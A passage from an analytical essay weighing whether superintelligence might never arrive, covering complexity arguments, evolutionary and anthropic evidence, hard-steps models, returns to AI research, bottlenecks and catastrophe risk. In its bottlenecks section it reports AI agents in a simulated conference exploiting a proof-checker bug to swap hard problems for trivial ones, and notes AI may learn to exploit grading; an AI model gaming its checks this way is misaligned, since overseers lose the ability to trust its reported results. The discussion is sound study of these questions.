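| Claim | Example | What a proof would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No program can produce human-level language | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems | all digital computers |
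| A program can, but it would take too long to run | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem | all digital computers of realistic size |
| A fast program exists, but nobody can learn it from a feasible amount of data | the Ingenia theorem | learning from examples |
| Language models can't represent the program | the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" | language models |
| The task isn't a computation at all | the argument that text without contact with the world can't teach meaning | systems trained only on text |

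The physicist Penrose holds that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given program can't prove. The philosopher Fodor argued that thinking requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which of one's many beliefs a new fact affects. This problem is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly, so a machine wouldn't have to either.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments are claims about learning, even when they sound more fundamental. This matters for "never" because claims about learning are usually the narrowest. They typically concern one type of system and one type of data, and someone could build a superintelligence in another way.

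A proof that superintelligence is unreachable would have to define it mathematically, which nobody has done even for human-level intelligence. It would then have to show that superintelligence itself is hard to reach, not just that it belongs to a broad class of problems that includes some hard ones. The proof would also have to cover every possible method, including copying the brain and imitating evolution.

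The proof would need actual numbers too. Complexity theory describes how the computation required grows as problems become larger, but that doesn't determine whether a problem of a given size is out of reach. Suppose that a problem of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/100) operations. With *n* = 1,000, that is about a thousand operations. With *n* = 10,000, it is about 10^30, roughly ten times the training run that Forethought assumed for GPT-6. With *n* = 30,000, it is about 10^90, far beyond any physical computer. Whether the problem can be solved in practice therefore depends on its size, and nobody knows what size to assign to a human mind.

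Any such proof must also be consistent with the existence of people. Guerzhoy considers someone who thinks that physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, and also that producing such beings is computationally intractable. That person has to accept either that P = NP, which would mean that many problems thought to be intractable have fast solutions, or that something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the standard view that P ≠ NP than believe in such an unlikely event.

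Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this choice by pointing out that evolution worked by selecting animals that survived and reproduced, not by learning from recordings of human behaviour. A limit on learning from examples therefore doesn't apply to it. But engineers could also let programs compete and keep the best ones, and the theorem wouldn't apply to that method either.

### Evolution as a search that succeeded

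Philosophers and roboticists, including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, have argued from evolution that human-level AI is feasible. In evolution, small random changes spread when they help an organism leave more offspring. The process has no foresight, doesn't aim at intelligence, and can't easily transfer a good design from one species to another. Engineers don't have these limits, so they should be able to find a design with less effort than evolution required.

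Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Their main concern is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds containing observers can be observed. Anyone who asks whether intelligence evolved on their own planet will find that it did, whether it evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^30. Its evolution on Earth may therefore provide very little evidence about how hard it is to produce.

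Evolution is limited evidence about how hard intelligence is to find, and how limited depends on a dispute about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if they were a random member of the group of observers that actually exists. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should also treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers.

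Suppose the universe has a trillion suitable planets. Intelligence is either easy and evolves on one planet in a thousand, for a total of a billion planets, or hard and evolves on one in a billion, for a total of a thousand. Before considering their own existence, someone gives each case a 50% chance. The self-sampling assumption leaves those chances unchanged, because in both cases every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption favours the easy case by a million to one, because that case has a million times as many observers (if each planet with intelligent life has about the same number).

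The size of the universe also matters. If there were only a million suitable planets, intelligence would have about a 0.1% chance of evolving anywhere in the hard case. The existence of any observers would then favour the easy case by about a thousand to one, even under the self-sampling assumption. But astronomers have good reason to think the universe is very large, so this argument gives little support for the easy case.

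Both assumptions have consequences that are hard to accept. Someone who follows the self-indication assumption can become almost certain, without making any observations, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers. The self-sampling assumption supports the doomsday argument, in which people infer from their place in the order of births that humanity will probably die out fairly soon. Philosophers haven't settled which assumption is right, so a forecaster who relies on evolution should give some weight to both.

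### Octopuses and crows

Shulman and Bostrom find better evidence in animals that evolved intelligence separately from humans. Octopuses solve puzzles and open jars, although their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Crows and their relatives make tools and plan ahead, and their lineage split from that of mammals about 320 million years ago. Elephants and dolphins are also examples, though they are more closely related to humans.

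The selection effect guarantees that observers find an unbroken path from the first life to themselves, but not that they find intelligence in distant relatives such as octopuses. If complex problem-solving were extremely unlikely to evolve, most observers would find it only among their own close relatives.

Suppose that 20 groups of animals each had an independent opportunity to become good at solving problems. The probability that at least one would succeed is 88% if each group had a 10% chance, but only 0.002% if each had a one-in-a-million chance. Seeing at least one success therefore favours the 10% chance by about 44,000 to one. The number of groups and both chances are invented, but most other choices would also favour the higher chance.

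Some selection effect remains, because all these animals evolved on Earth, which may be unusually favourable to brains of every kind. They also inherited nerve cells, or the genes behind them, from common ancestors, so we can't infer from repeated evolution how hard those were to evolve. These animals show that much of the path towards human intelligence is not very hard, but none of them has a language like ours or does science, and that last part of the path happened only once.

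Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such considerations can answer the selection-effects objection fully or at least partly, depending on which assumption is right. They think the evolutionary argument still has other problems, including that engineers would need enough computing power or insight to replace a search that took hundreds of millions of years.

### Hard steps

Humans appeared fairly late in the time available for complex life on Earth, which is another clue to how hard intelligence is to evolve. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and complex life may have only another billion years or so because the Sun is slowly growing brighter. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence depends on one or more hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable.

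Suppose there are *k* such steps, which have to happen in order, and that step *i* has a small constant chance λ_i of happening each year. The chance that all of them happen within the habitable time *T* is approximately

λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_*k* × *T*^*k*/*k*!.

On almost every planet, at least one step fails to happen in time. On the few planets where all of them happen, their dates are scattered like *k* random points between 0 and *T*. The average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one are then both *T*/(*k* + 1). If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared with 1 billion years left, the best fit is about four or five hard steps.

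That result does not depend on the rates λ_i. On planets where intelligence eventually evolves, a step with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in time takes as long, on average, as a step with a one-in-a-billion chance. The dates can therefore indicate roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and human intelligence itself. Most of these don't matter for AI, because engineers start with computers and don't have to reinvent the cell. Even if the origin of life was extremely unlikely, that would not make superintelligence harder to build. Only the steps between the first nervous systems and human minds could also be obstacles for engineers.

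The model suggests that there were few hard steps after nervous systems appeared, roughly 600 million years ago. If humans were the last of five hard steps, the other four fell at random in the 4.5 billion years before. On average, about half a step (4 × 600/4,500 ≈ 0.5) would fall in those 600 million years. The chance that one fell within the last 15 million years, roughly as long as great apes have existed, is only about 1%. Producing an ape's brain and turning it into a human one were therefore probably not both hard steps. One of them could still have been, and the model can't rule out the change from ape to human, which is also the part with no other examples.

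The evolution of intelligence may have involved no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright argue that humans appeared late because Earth didn't become suitable for them until late in its history. For instance, animals with large, active bodies need plenty of oxygen, and for most of that history the atmosphere didn't contain enough. On this view, each major development followed reasonably quickly once the environment allowed it.

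Carter's model is appealing partly because certain developments seem to have happened only once. Mills and his co-authors offer two other explanations. A development may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first lineage to make the change may have taken over the available resources, leaving other lineages no chance to repeat it. Humans could be an example, since they now occupy so much of the planet that a second technological species would struggle to emerge.

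If Mills and his co-authors are right, human-level intelligence is a fairly normal outcome on a planet like Earth, and its evolution is good evidence that finding intelligence isn't prohibitively hard. But their proposal and Carter's both fit the timing on Earth, the only planet with data. Geologists and biologists may be able to test parts of the dispute, for example by looking for extinct lineages that made one of the supposedly unique changes independently.

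### The computation behind evolution

A slow method that certainly works would set an upper limit on the difficulty of the search for intelligence. Ajeya Cotra estimated this limit in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. One of her reference points was the computation in all the nervous systems that evolution produced on the way to humans.

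She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, that a typical one was like a small worm and performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, and that the process took about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these three numbers gives her estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

A training run of 10^29 FLOP, the figure Forethought used for GPT-6, is a trillionth of 10^41 FLOP. All the data centres in the IEA's projection for 2030, running today's chips at full speed, would need about 3 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. If they used the same electricity but computed at the Landauer limit, they would need about 900 years.

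Cotra didn't think AI would have to repeat evolution. She gave the evolution reference point 10% of her total weight and divided another 80% among five smaller ones derived from the brain and the genome. She left the last 10% for the possibility that the task needs more computation than any of the six implied. In her framework, most of any chance of never would fall within that last 10%, but the 10% also includes cases where people might eventually supply the extra computation or find better algorithms.

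Her total is too low as an upper limit for at least two reasons. It includes only nervous systems, but evolution also needed bodies and a world for them to live in, and simulating those could take more computation than simulating the brains. It also ignores the selection effect. If a planet like Earth produces human-level intelligence only with probability *p*, repeating the process until it succeeded would take 1/*p* attempts on average, for a total computation of 10^41/*p*.

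We can use the earlier even-spread model for problems of unknown difficulty to turn this into a rough chance that human-level AI is unreachable. We assume that 10^29 FLOP is not enough, that 10^41/*p* certainly is, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude in between. Forethought's estimates of how much chips could improve and how many could be made imply that runs could reach about 10^40 FLOP on Earth, and about 10^49 with all the Sun's light.

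| Chance that a planet like Earth succeeds (*p*) | Computation to repeat evolution | Unreachable on Earth | Unreachable with the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | 10^41 | 8% | 0% |
| 10^−3 | 10^44 | 27% | 0% |
| 10^−9 | 10^50 | 48% | 5% |
| 10^−20 | 10^61 | 66% | 38% |

The percentages leave out better software, which would lower them, and any chance that development stops before reaching these limits, which would raise them. They also assume that needing to repeat almost all of evolution is at least as likely as each easier possibility. AI research so far gives little reason to assume this. Systems that write software and prove theorems took a tiny fraction of evolution's computation, partly because they learn from text that people had already written. The table is more useful for showing how much depends on *p*, since evolution sets a helpful limit if Earth was typical but hardly any limit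 if Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

The evidence from evolution concerns only human-level minds. Evolution has never produced a superintelligence, so a forecaster who fully accepts this evidence still has to estimate how hard it is to go beyond human level. But the absence of an evolved superintelligence isn't strong evidence that one is impossible, because modern humans have existed for only about 300,000 years and brains have to grow inside bodies that can feed them.

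### An argument from being human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, applies reasoning about observers directly to the future. He starts from the fact that other animals greatly outnumber humans, and many of them are probably conscious. If people should expect to be typical observers, it is odd to be human. He resolves this by weighting each moment of experience by the amount of consciousness in it, so a human moment counts for much more than a mouse's.

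A conscious superintelligence would then count for much more than a human. Pereira defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the cleverest person in intelligence by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that if anyone builds one, many will probably follow, and most of the consciousness in the history of the universe would then belong to them, so it would be extremely surprising to be a human. He concludes that such AIs will probably never become dominant, and that this makes it less likely that people will ever create one.

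Pereira considers two ways the argument could fail. Future computers might mostly run simulations of human-like beings, or digital minds might not be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued. Pereira finds neither likely enough to defeat the argument. But the possibility that digital minds aren't conscious is serious, since a superintelligence could design factories and prove theorems without having any experiences, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require them.

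The weakest premise is the sampling rule. Suppose two futures start out equally likely. One contains only 1 unit of human consciousness, and the other contains the same unit plus 999,999 units of superintelligent consciousness. Under Pereira's rule, being human is certain in the first future and has a one-in-a-million chance in the second, so he should favour the first by a million to one. But if someone also applies the self-indication assumption, with the same weighting by consciousness, the second future becomes a million times more likely relative to the first, because it contains a million times as much consciousness. The two factors cancel, and the futures are equally likely again.

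Pereira's argument therefore depends on the same unsettled dispute as the evidence from evolution, which is whether to accept the self-indication assumption. Rejecting it raises the probability of never in both cases, since it leaves less reason to think that intelligence was easy to evolve and more reason to take Pereira seriously. Someone who accepts it can treat human evolution as strong evidence that the search for intelligence is manageable, and can set Pereira's argument aside. Even if his assumptions hold, his conclusion is about conscious beings in the universe as a whole, so superintelligence could be rare elsewhere and still arrive on Earth.

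## Whether progress could level off before superintelligence

Evolution shows at most that human-level intelligence is within reach. AI could get that far, or somewhat further, and then stop improving. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in detail that growth in machine intelligence will slow down. Other researchers have modelled what happens once AI systems do AI research, and in some of their models progress speeds up instead.

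### Why progress might slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) rejects the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that explosive growth would follow.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, because the industry increased its research enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, since the difficulty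 comes from the subject and not from whoever studies it.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

Finally, better hardware and software may not raise intelligence in proportion. The computing power used for chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding grew exponentially, while performance rose roughly in a straight line. The best chips had about 33 million times more transistors in 2022 than in 1972, but few people would say computers were 33 million times more intelligent.

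That straight line partly reflects the choice of scale. On the Elo scale for chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The steady rise was enough to take chess programs past every human player.

Thorstad finds the arguments for an explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent designer always builds a proportionately more intelligent machine. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people, helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of a field can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom modelled the speed of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. He inferred from Moore's law that the difficulty falls as systems improve.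 This assumed that effort had stayed roughly constant, but it had risen enormously.

These criticisms leave room for a slow arrival, because a lack of support for explosive growth is not evidence that growth will stop. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He also called the growth assumptions "implausible" in an earlier version of his paper, but "undersupported" in the version published in *Philosophical Studies* (Thorstad 2024).

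### What changes when AI does the research

The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort eighteen-fold. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company whose AI systems were as capable as its researchers could increase the number of those systems it runs about twenty-fold within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Ideas would still get harder to find, but the number of researchers looking for them could grow faster than it ever has.

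Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates it with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

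If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where each doubling requires twice as much work as the last but there are twice as many researchers to do it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

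d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is software quality and *E* is research effort. A higher β means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, and a higher λ means extra researchers add more. The returns to research are *r* = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to software quality, and the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β), where *c* is a constant.

The table shows how long software would take to improve by a given factor if the first doubling after full automation takes one month and *r* never changes.

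| Returns to research (*r*) | 1,000 times better | 1 million times better | 1 billion times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years | 87,000 years | 89 million years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 91 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 1.4 | 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 5.6 months |

The bottom row can't continue indefinitely. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. The rows with *r* below 1 matter more for "never". They show progress slowing down a great deal, but it has no ceiling. If β exceeds λ by an amount δ, the solution of the equation is

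*A*^δ = *A*_0^δ + δ*ct*,

where *A*_0 is the starting quality. The right-hand side grows without limit, so *A* does too. A constant number of human researchers gives the same kind of curve, with β in place of δ. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, likewise distinguish growth that would reach infinity on a particular date from growth that is merely unlimited. Superintelligence requires neither, as long as growth continues far enough.

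Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but that two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. At the central values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it.

Researchers need computing power for experiments, so a shortage of it could hold back progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the 2025 article with Ho and Whitfill's estimates, also reports that one way of accounting for this need cuts the estimated returns about threefold, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four leading AI companies and got conflicting results. Chan and colleagues interpret the data as ruling out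 an explosion from software alone if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because they would be short of computing power. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that acceleration would probably end once developers can no longer shorten the time between AI generations. Both arguments are about the speed of progress, and neither sets a limit on how far it could eventually go.

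### When a slowdown becomes "never"

Diminishing returns alone would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. For superintelligence never to arrive, progress would have to reach a limit below that level, or research effort would have to fade away.

Software progress has a ceiling if the returns to research shrink fast enough. Suppose the next doubling of total research doubles software quality, the one after that yields half a doubling, the next a quarter, and so on. These gains add up to two doublings, so software never becomes more than four times as good. For the first few years, this curve could be hard to distinguish from one with steady returns and no ceiling.

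Fading effort has a similar effect. If all AI research so far equals ten years of work at today's rate, and effort shrinks by 5% a year, all future research will add only about twenty years' worth. Total research then triples, and software improves by a factor of 3^*r*, which is about 2.2 if *r* is 0.7 and 4.7 if *r* is 1.4. But if effort levelled off at even 1% of today's rate instead of continuing to shrink, total research would grow without limit, although the next tripling would take thousands of years.

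Thorstad's point that intelligence lags behind its inputs doesn't change this. Even if intelligence rises only with the logarithm of software quality, it keeps rising as long as software quality grows without limit.

### Obstacles that slow progress and obstacles that stop it

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, and leave open how serious each one is. The bottlenecks include research getting harder, which is the effect *r* measures, and people choosing to slow progress.

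Developers may run out of good training data. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. AI systems can partly make up for the shortage by attempting problems in mathematics or programming and learning from which attempts succeed. People become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads, so there are ways to learn from far less text. A shortage would slow progress until someone found such a method for AI.

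Progress may also become too expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If spending stopped growing, the cost of a given task would still fall about fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. If chips stopped improving too, it would cost about $17,000. High costs could stop progress permanently only if chips and algorithms both stopped improving before superintelligence became affordable.

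The neural networks behind today's AI may be the wrong approach. Giving current models more time to think, for instance, stops helping fairly quickly. If the approach is wrong, progress could halt for years, but the halt would be permanent only if nobody ever found a better one.

The problem of evaluating an AI's answers is harder to dismiss. Training rewards an AI for good answers, which requires telling them apart from bad ones. Once the AI is better than the people grading it, they can no longer do this reliably, and its progress may stall. It may also learn to exploit the grading.

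Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. When the agents got stuck, one discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

Progress can continue wherever it is easier to check an answer than to find one. A computer can verify a proof that no person could have found. A chess program that plays against itself needs no human judge, because the rules determine who won. In medicine or business, feedback comes more slowly. A new drug may need years of trials, for example, and AI might improve only as fast as results arrive.

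The evaluation problem could be permanent in fields where there is never a way to tell which answer was better, perhaps including parts of ethics and philosophy. A machine might then surpass everyone in mathematics, engineering and medicine while its judgement in those fields stayed ordinary. If there are many such fields, the machine would never meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest. But it is unclear what it would mean to greatly exceed humans in a field where nobody can ever recognise a better answer.

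The other bottleneck that might be permanent is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind report's co-authors. Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts like these, because someone who experiences the world has to connect symbols to it. If he is right, an AI without experience could recombine human ideas with superhuman speed and memory, but it could never go beyond the concepts it was given.

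Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity. But no human reader of the same texts could have done so either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and intermediate ideas to get from Newton to Einstein, so a fairer test would give the model instruments and let it build on its own results.

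If experiments are all AI needs to form new concepts, the barrier only limits it to the speed of laboratory work. The barrier stops software permanently only if Lerchner's stronger claim is true, that discovery requires conscious experience and no program can have it. That claim depends on unsettled questions about consciousness, and it is false if an unconscious machine with cameras, robots and laboratories could find useful new concepts by testing its predictions. Even if the claim is true, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might collectively surpass people.

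### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Progress would also level off if people were already close to the highest possible intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) examines this possibility using a measure he developed with Shane Legg. It averages how well an agent achieves its goals across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores range from 0 to 1. AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run, has the highest possible score, so intelligence has an upper limit on this measure.

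An upper limit rules out superintelligence only if most fields are like noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, leaving no room for a machine to do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but working it out would take far more computation than any practical computer can perform. Even the best human players therefore fall far short of perfect play, and chess programs already play much better than they do. Hutter doubts that people are near the limit, but says he can't rule it out.

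In some fields, people probably already perform close to the best possible level. If chance largely determines next month's share prices, even an ideal forecaster might do only slightly better than a good analyst. Enough fields like this would make superintelligence impossible if the phrase "virtually all domains" in its definition is read strictly. It seems more reasonable to exclude fields where nobody could do much better from the definition.

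### Copying and speeding up human-level AI

If AI stopped improving at the human level, developers could still run more copies of it and run them faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of one. On research tasks of up to eight hours, AI models used about 500,000 tokens per task on average. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

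DeepMind's test for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. Twenty million AI researchers could do it in about four days if they could divide it perfectly.

Human-level AI systems working in parallel couldn't divide up all of their work, because some steps have to wait for others. Higher speed would help. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would do forty years of thinking in about two weeks. AI systems can also share what they learn in ways that people can't, and a developer can copy a system that has mastered a job, including everything it remembers. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would not amount to superintelligence.

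But many human-level minds don't necessarily add up to a much better one. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. He also argues that speed is not the same as intelligence, since humans differ from dogs in more than how fast they think. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

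Copies of the same model also tend to share its blind spots. If a million experts work independently and each has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. But if a shared blind spot makes every copy of a model fail in the same way, a million copies have no better chance than one.

The strength of this objection depends on where AI levels off. If it stops at the level of the median person, a million copies may be no better at physics than a million average people. If it matches the best human in every field, a single copy has a wider range of expertise than any person. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence. A plateau is therefore most likely to prevent superintelligence if it comes well below the level of the best experts, or if AI permanently lacks some ability that extra copies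 and speed can't replace. A crowd of copies may also not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it may not count as a single intellect.

### The evidence of 2026

AI progress did not level off in 2026. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof about fluid flow, AI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, according to Genewein and colleagues. Many were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

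AI working on its own found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it.

AI is also doing more of the research on AI. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems at Anthropic did 1% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. They also cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks AI can complete, judged by how long the tasks take human experts. That length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three.

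These results show that AI had not plateaued by 2025. They also show that systems trained largely on human writing can go beyond what people have achieved, at least in mathematics, where AI has proved things that nobody had proved before.

AI's results in mathematics and programming don't refute the idea that AI will level off in fields with slow or unclear feedback, because a computer can check a proof and programmers can test whether a software repair works. A new proof also doesn't necessarily contain a new basic concept, so the strong form of the abstraction barrier could still be true. Even in programming, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

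The growing automation of AI research does not prove that an intelligence explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that productivity gains from automation were probably approaching the necessary threshold but had not reached it. Thorstad's doubts about an explosion could still prove right. That would not make "never" much more likely, since ordinary progress could also lead to superintelligence.

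AI progress could still level off later, because even accelerating growth can end. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the acceleration predicted an infinite population in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, long before the Earth ran out of room.

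## Whether development could stop for good

AI development could also stop for reasons unrelated to how hard the remaining problems are. A catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that does the research, governments could ban the research, or the number of researchers could dwindle to nothing. Only a permanent stop would prevent superintelligence, since one lasting a few decades or centuries would just delay it.

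*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a reason to think that only a general halt to technological development could rule out superintelligence for good. Its technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". On this view, funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. Even if nobody works on a technology directly, better instruments and understanding keep making it easier to develop, until it takes very little effort. A world that lost interest in superintelligence would presumably still improve its computers for weather forecasts and medical scans, and a small group could later use those computers to work on superintelligence.

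Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could fail. One is that a technology is physically possible but so difficult that even unlimited effort would not produce it. He doubts that a long series of hard steps would make a technology unreachable, because if each step is feasible, completing them all only takes time. The difficulty would have to be one that can't be broken into smaller steps, as with a system so complex and so intolerant of errors that engineers could neither build it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. AI has not been like that so far, since developers constantly test and sell systems that only partly work.

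The conjecture could also fail if people left one feasible technology undeveloped for ever while continuing to develop others, for example under a lasting ban on superintelligence alone.

### Catastrophe

The formula given earlier for a permanent stop that competes with the arrival of superintelligence takes only a few steps to derive. Let *h* be the yearly chance that superintelligence arrives and *e* the yearly chance of an event that ends development permanently, both constant. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(*h* + *e*)*t*). The chance that development then ends within the next short interval d*t* is *e* d*t*. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future time gives

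P(never) = ∫ *e* × exp(−(*h* + *e*)*t*) d*t*, from 0 to ∞, = *e*/(*h* + *e*).

With *h* = 2% and *e* = 0.1% a year, this is 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so if both were ten times higher, the answer would be the same.

Few people have published estimates of *e*, and those that Bostrom collected are old. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, or about 0.07% a year if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%, which implies a risk of about 0.7% a year. The table combines these rates and two others with different chances of superintelligence arriving.

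| Yearly chance of a permanent end (*e*) | *h* = 10% | *h* = 2% | *h* = 0.5% | *h* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.07% (Leslie) | 0.7% | 3% | 12% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.7% (Rees) | 7% | 26% | 58% | 88% |

Leslie's and Rees's figures are probably too high to use for *e*. Bostrom suspects that scholars who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. Leslie also relied partly on the doomsday argument. Bostrom counts superintelligent machines among the main dangers, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would already have arrived, so *e* should include only other causes, such as engineered viruses or a dangerous AI that fell short of superintelligence.

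The right-hand column also assumes that the risk lasts as long as the search. Bostrom mentions several reasons the risk might fall after the next few centuries. For instance, people might settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. If the 0.1% risk lasted only 100 years and then vanished, the 50% in the table would drop to 9%. The 5% would drop only to 4%, because with *h* = 2% superintelligence would probably arrive within the first century.

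Most catastrophes would not end development permanently. Bostrom argues that even a pandemic that killed 95% of the world's population could leave enough people to start again, and he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity survives but never recovers from. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on.

Repeated collapses would probably not prevent superintelligence for ever either. Each new civilisation would have some chance of building it before collapsing. Unless that chance shrank towards zero fast enough from one cycle to the next, eventually either a civilisation would succeed or humanity would die out. An endless cycle would need a cause that destroys every advanced civilisation, never kills the whole species, and persists despite every attempt to counteract it.

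But recovery takes time, and something worse could happen in the meantime. Suppose that *h* is 2% and *e* is 0.1%, as before, but that civilisation also has a 0.2% chance of collapsing each year and then takes 1,000 years on average to rebuild. If the risk of a permanent end stays at 0.1% a year throughout, a collapsed civilisation is as likely to end permanently as to recover. Half of all collapses are therefore permanent, which in effect doubles *e* to 0.2%. The probability that superintelligence never arrives rises from 5% to 0.2/2.2, or about 9%.

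### How long a ban could last

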